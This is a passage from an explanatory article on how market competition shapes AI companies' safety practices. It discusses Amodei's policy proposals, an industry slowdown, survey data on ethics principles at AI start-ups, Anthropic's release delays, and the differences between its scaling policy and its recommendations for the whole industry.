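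American testing rules might not apply to the competitors that threaten the leaders most on price, which are large open-weight developers a few months behind them, many of them in China. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports and to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to data centres. His stated reason is to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. The measures would serve that purpose, and they would also directly hold back the leaders' cheapest rivals.

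An agreed slowdown has the same ambiguity. If all the leading companies trained new models less often, they could spend less on research while their existing models went out of date more slowly, and customers would wait longer for better products. The companies might want this for profit alone, as in an ordinary cartel, but in Gan's model the same slowdown greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. It is therefore impossible to tell from the proposal alone whether the motive is profit or safety. Von Thun prefers public rules to industry ones, and points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general models to test them and report serious incidents. Von Thun also wants rules that make it easier for customers to change provider.

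Evidence on smaller companies is older. In *Ethics and AI Startups*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues reported in August 2021 that 58 per cent of the AI start-ups they surveyed had adopted ethical principles. Because of their principles, 28 per cent of these companies had dropped training data, 30 per cent had dismissed an employee and 9 per cent had turned down business. That means only about one in 20 of all the start-ups surveyed had turned down business because of their principles. Actions that cost less in sales were more common. Among the start-ups with principles, 69 per cent had made more diverse hires and 46 per cent had considered diversity when choosing training data.

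The low share of start-ups that refused business doesn't show that competition made the others abandon their principles, because some may never have received an offer that conflicted with them. The start-ups also reported their own behavior, more than a year before ChatGPT turned AI into a mass market.

Bessen and colleagues found no link between a start-up's earlier funding and its adoption of AI ethics principles. Start-ups with ties to large technology companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft were more likely to have adopted principles, particularly if they shared data with those companies. The researchers suggest that the large companies may be setting norms by advising their customers and partners to follow their policies. They warn that such policies can especially burden small firms, but might also make a start-up more attractive to investors and larger partners.

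### What Anthropic would do if its rivals had to do the same

Nobody can observe the same AI company with and without competitors. The closest available comparison is between two delays at Anthropic. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Anthropic had the first version of Claude ready but delayed its release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was, Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event. In 2026, with strong rivals, it held Mythos back for about four months. But in 2022 the company was tiny and its model far less dangerous, so the difference between the two delays is weak evidence about the effect of competition.

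Comparing a company's safety spending from one year to the next doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because competition has grown as models have become more dangerous. Suppose stronger competition cut a company's safety spending by $10 million while more dangerous models raised it by $30 million. Outsiders would see an increase of $20 million and might conclude that competition hadn't reduced spending.

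Anthropic's scaling policy offers rough evidence of how competition affects its safety plans. One column lists what the company plans to do whatever others do, and another lists what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the two are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation even if other companies don't. They differ much more for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that companies developing such AI make a strong argument that even hackers backed by the most powerful states, or the company's own chief executive, couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Its plan for itself is to fund ambitious security research, record and monitor its development work, test its models and publish the results, without guaranteeing safety.

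In his November essay, Amodei says Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, Tech Trenches reports. He wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, so the company may extend its wait later. Competition probably explains part of the difference, since Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, according to thezvi. But asking for a law is much easier than obeying one, and Anthropic might want less than 60 days if Congress were about to agree.
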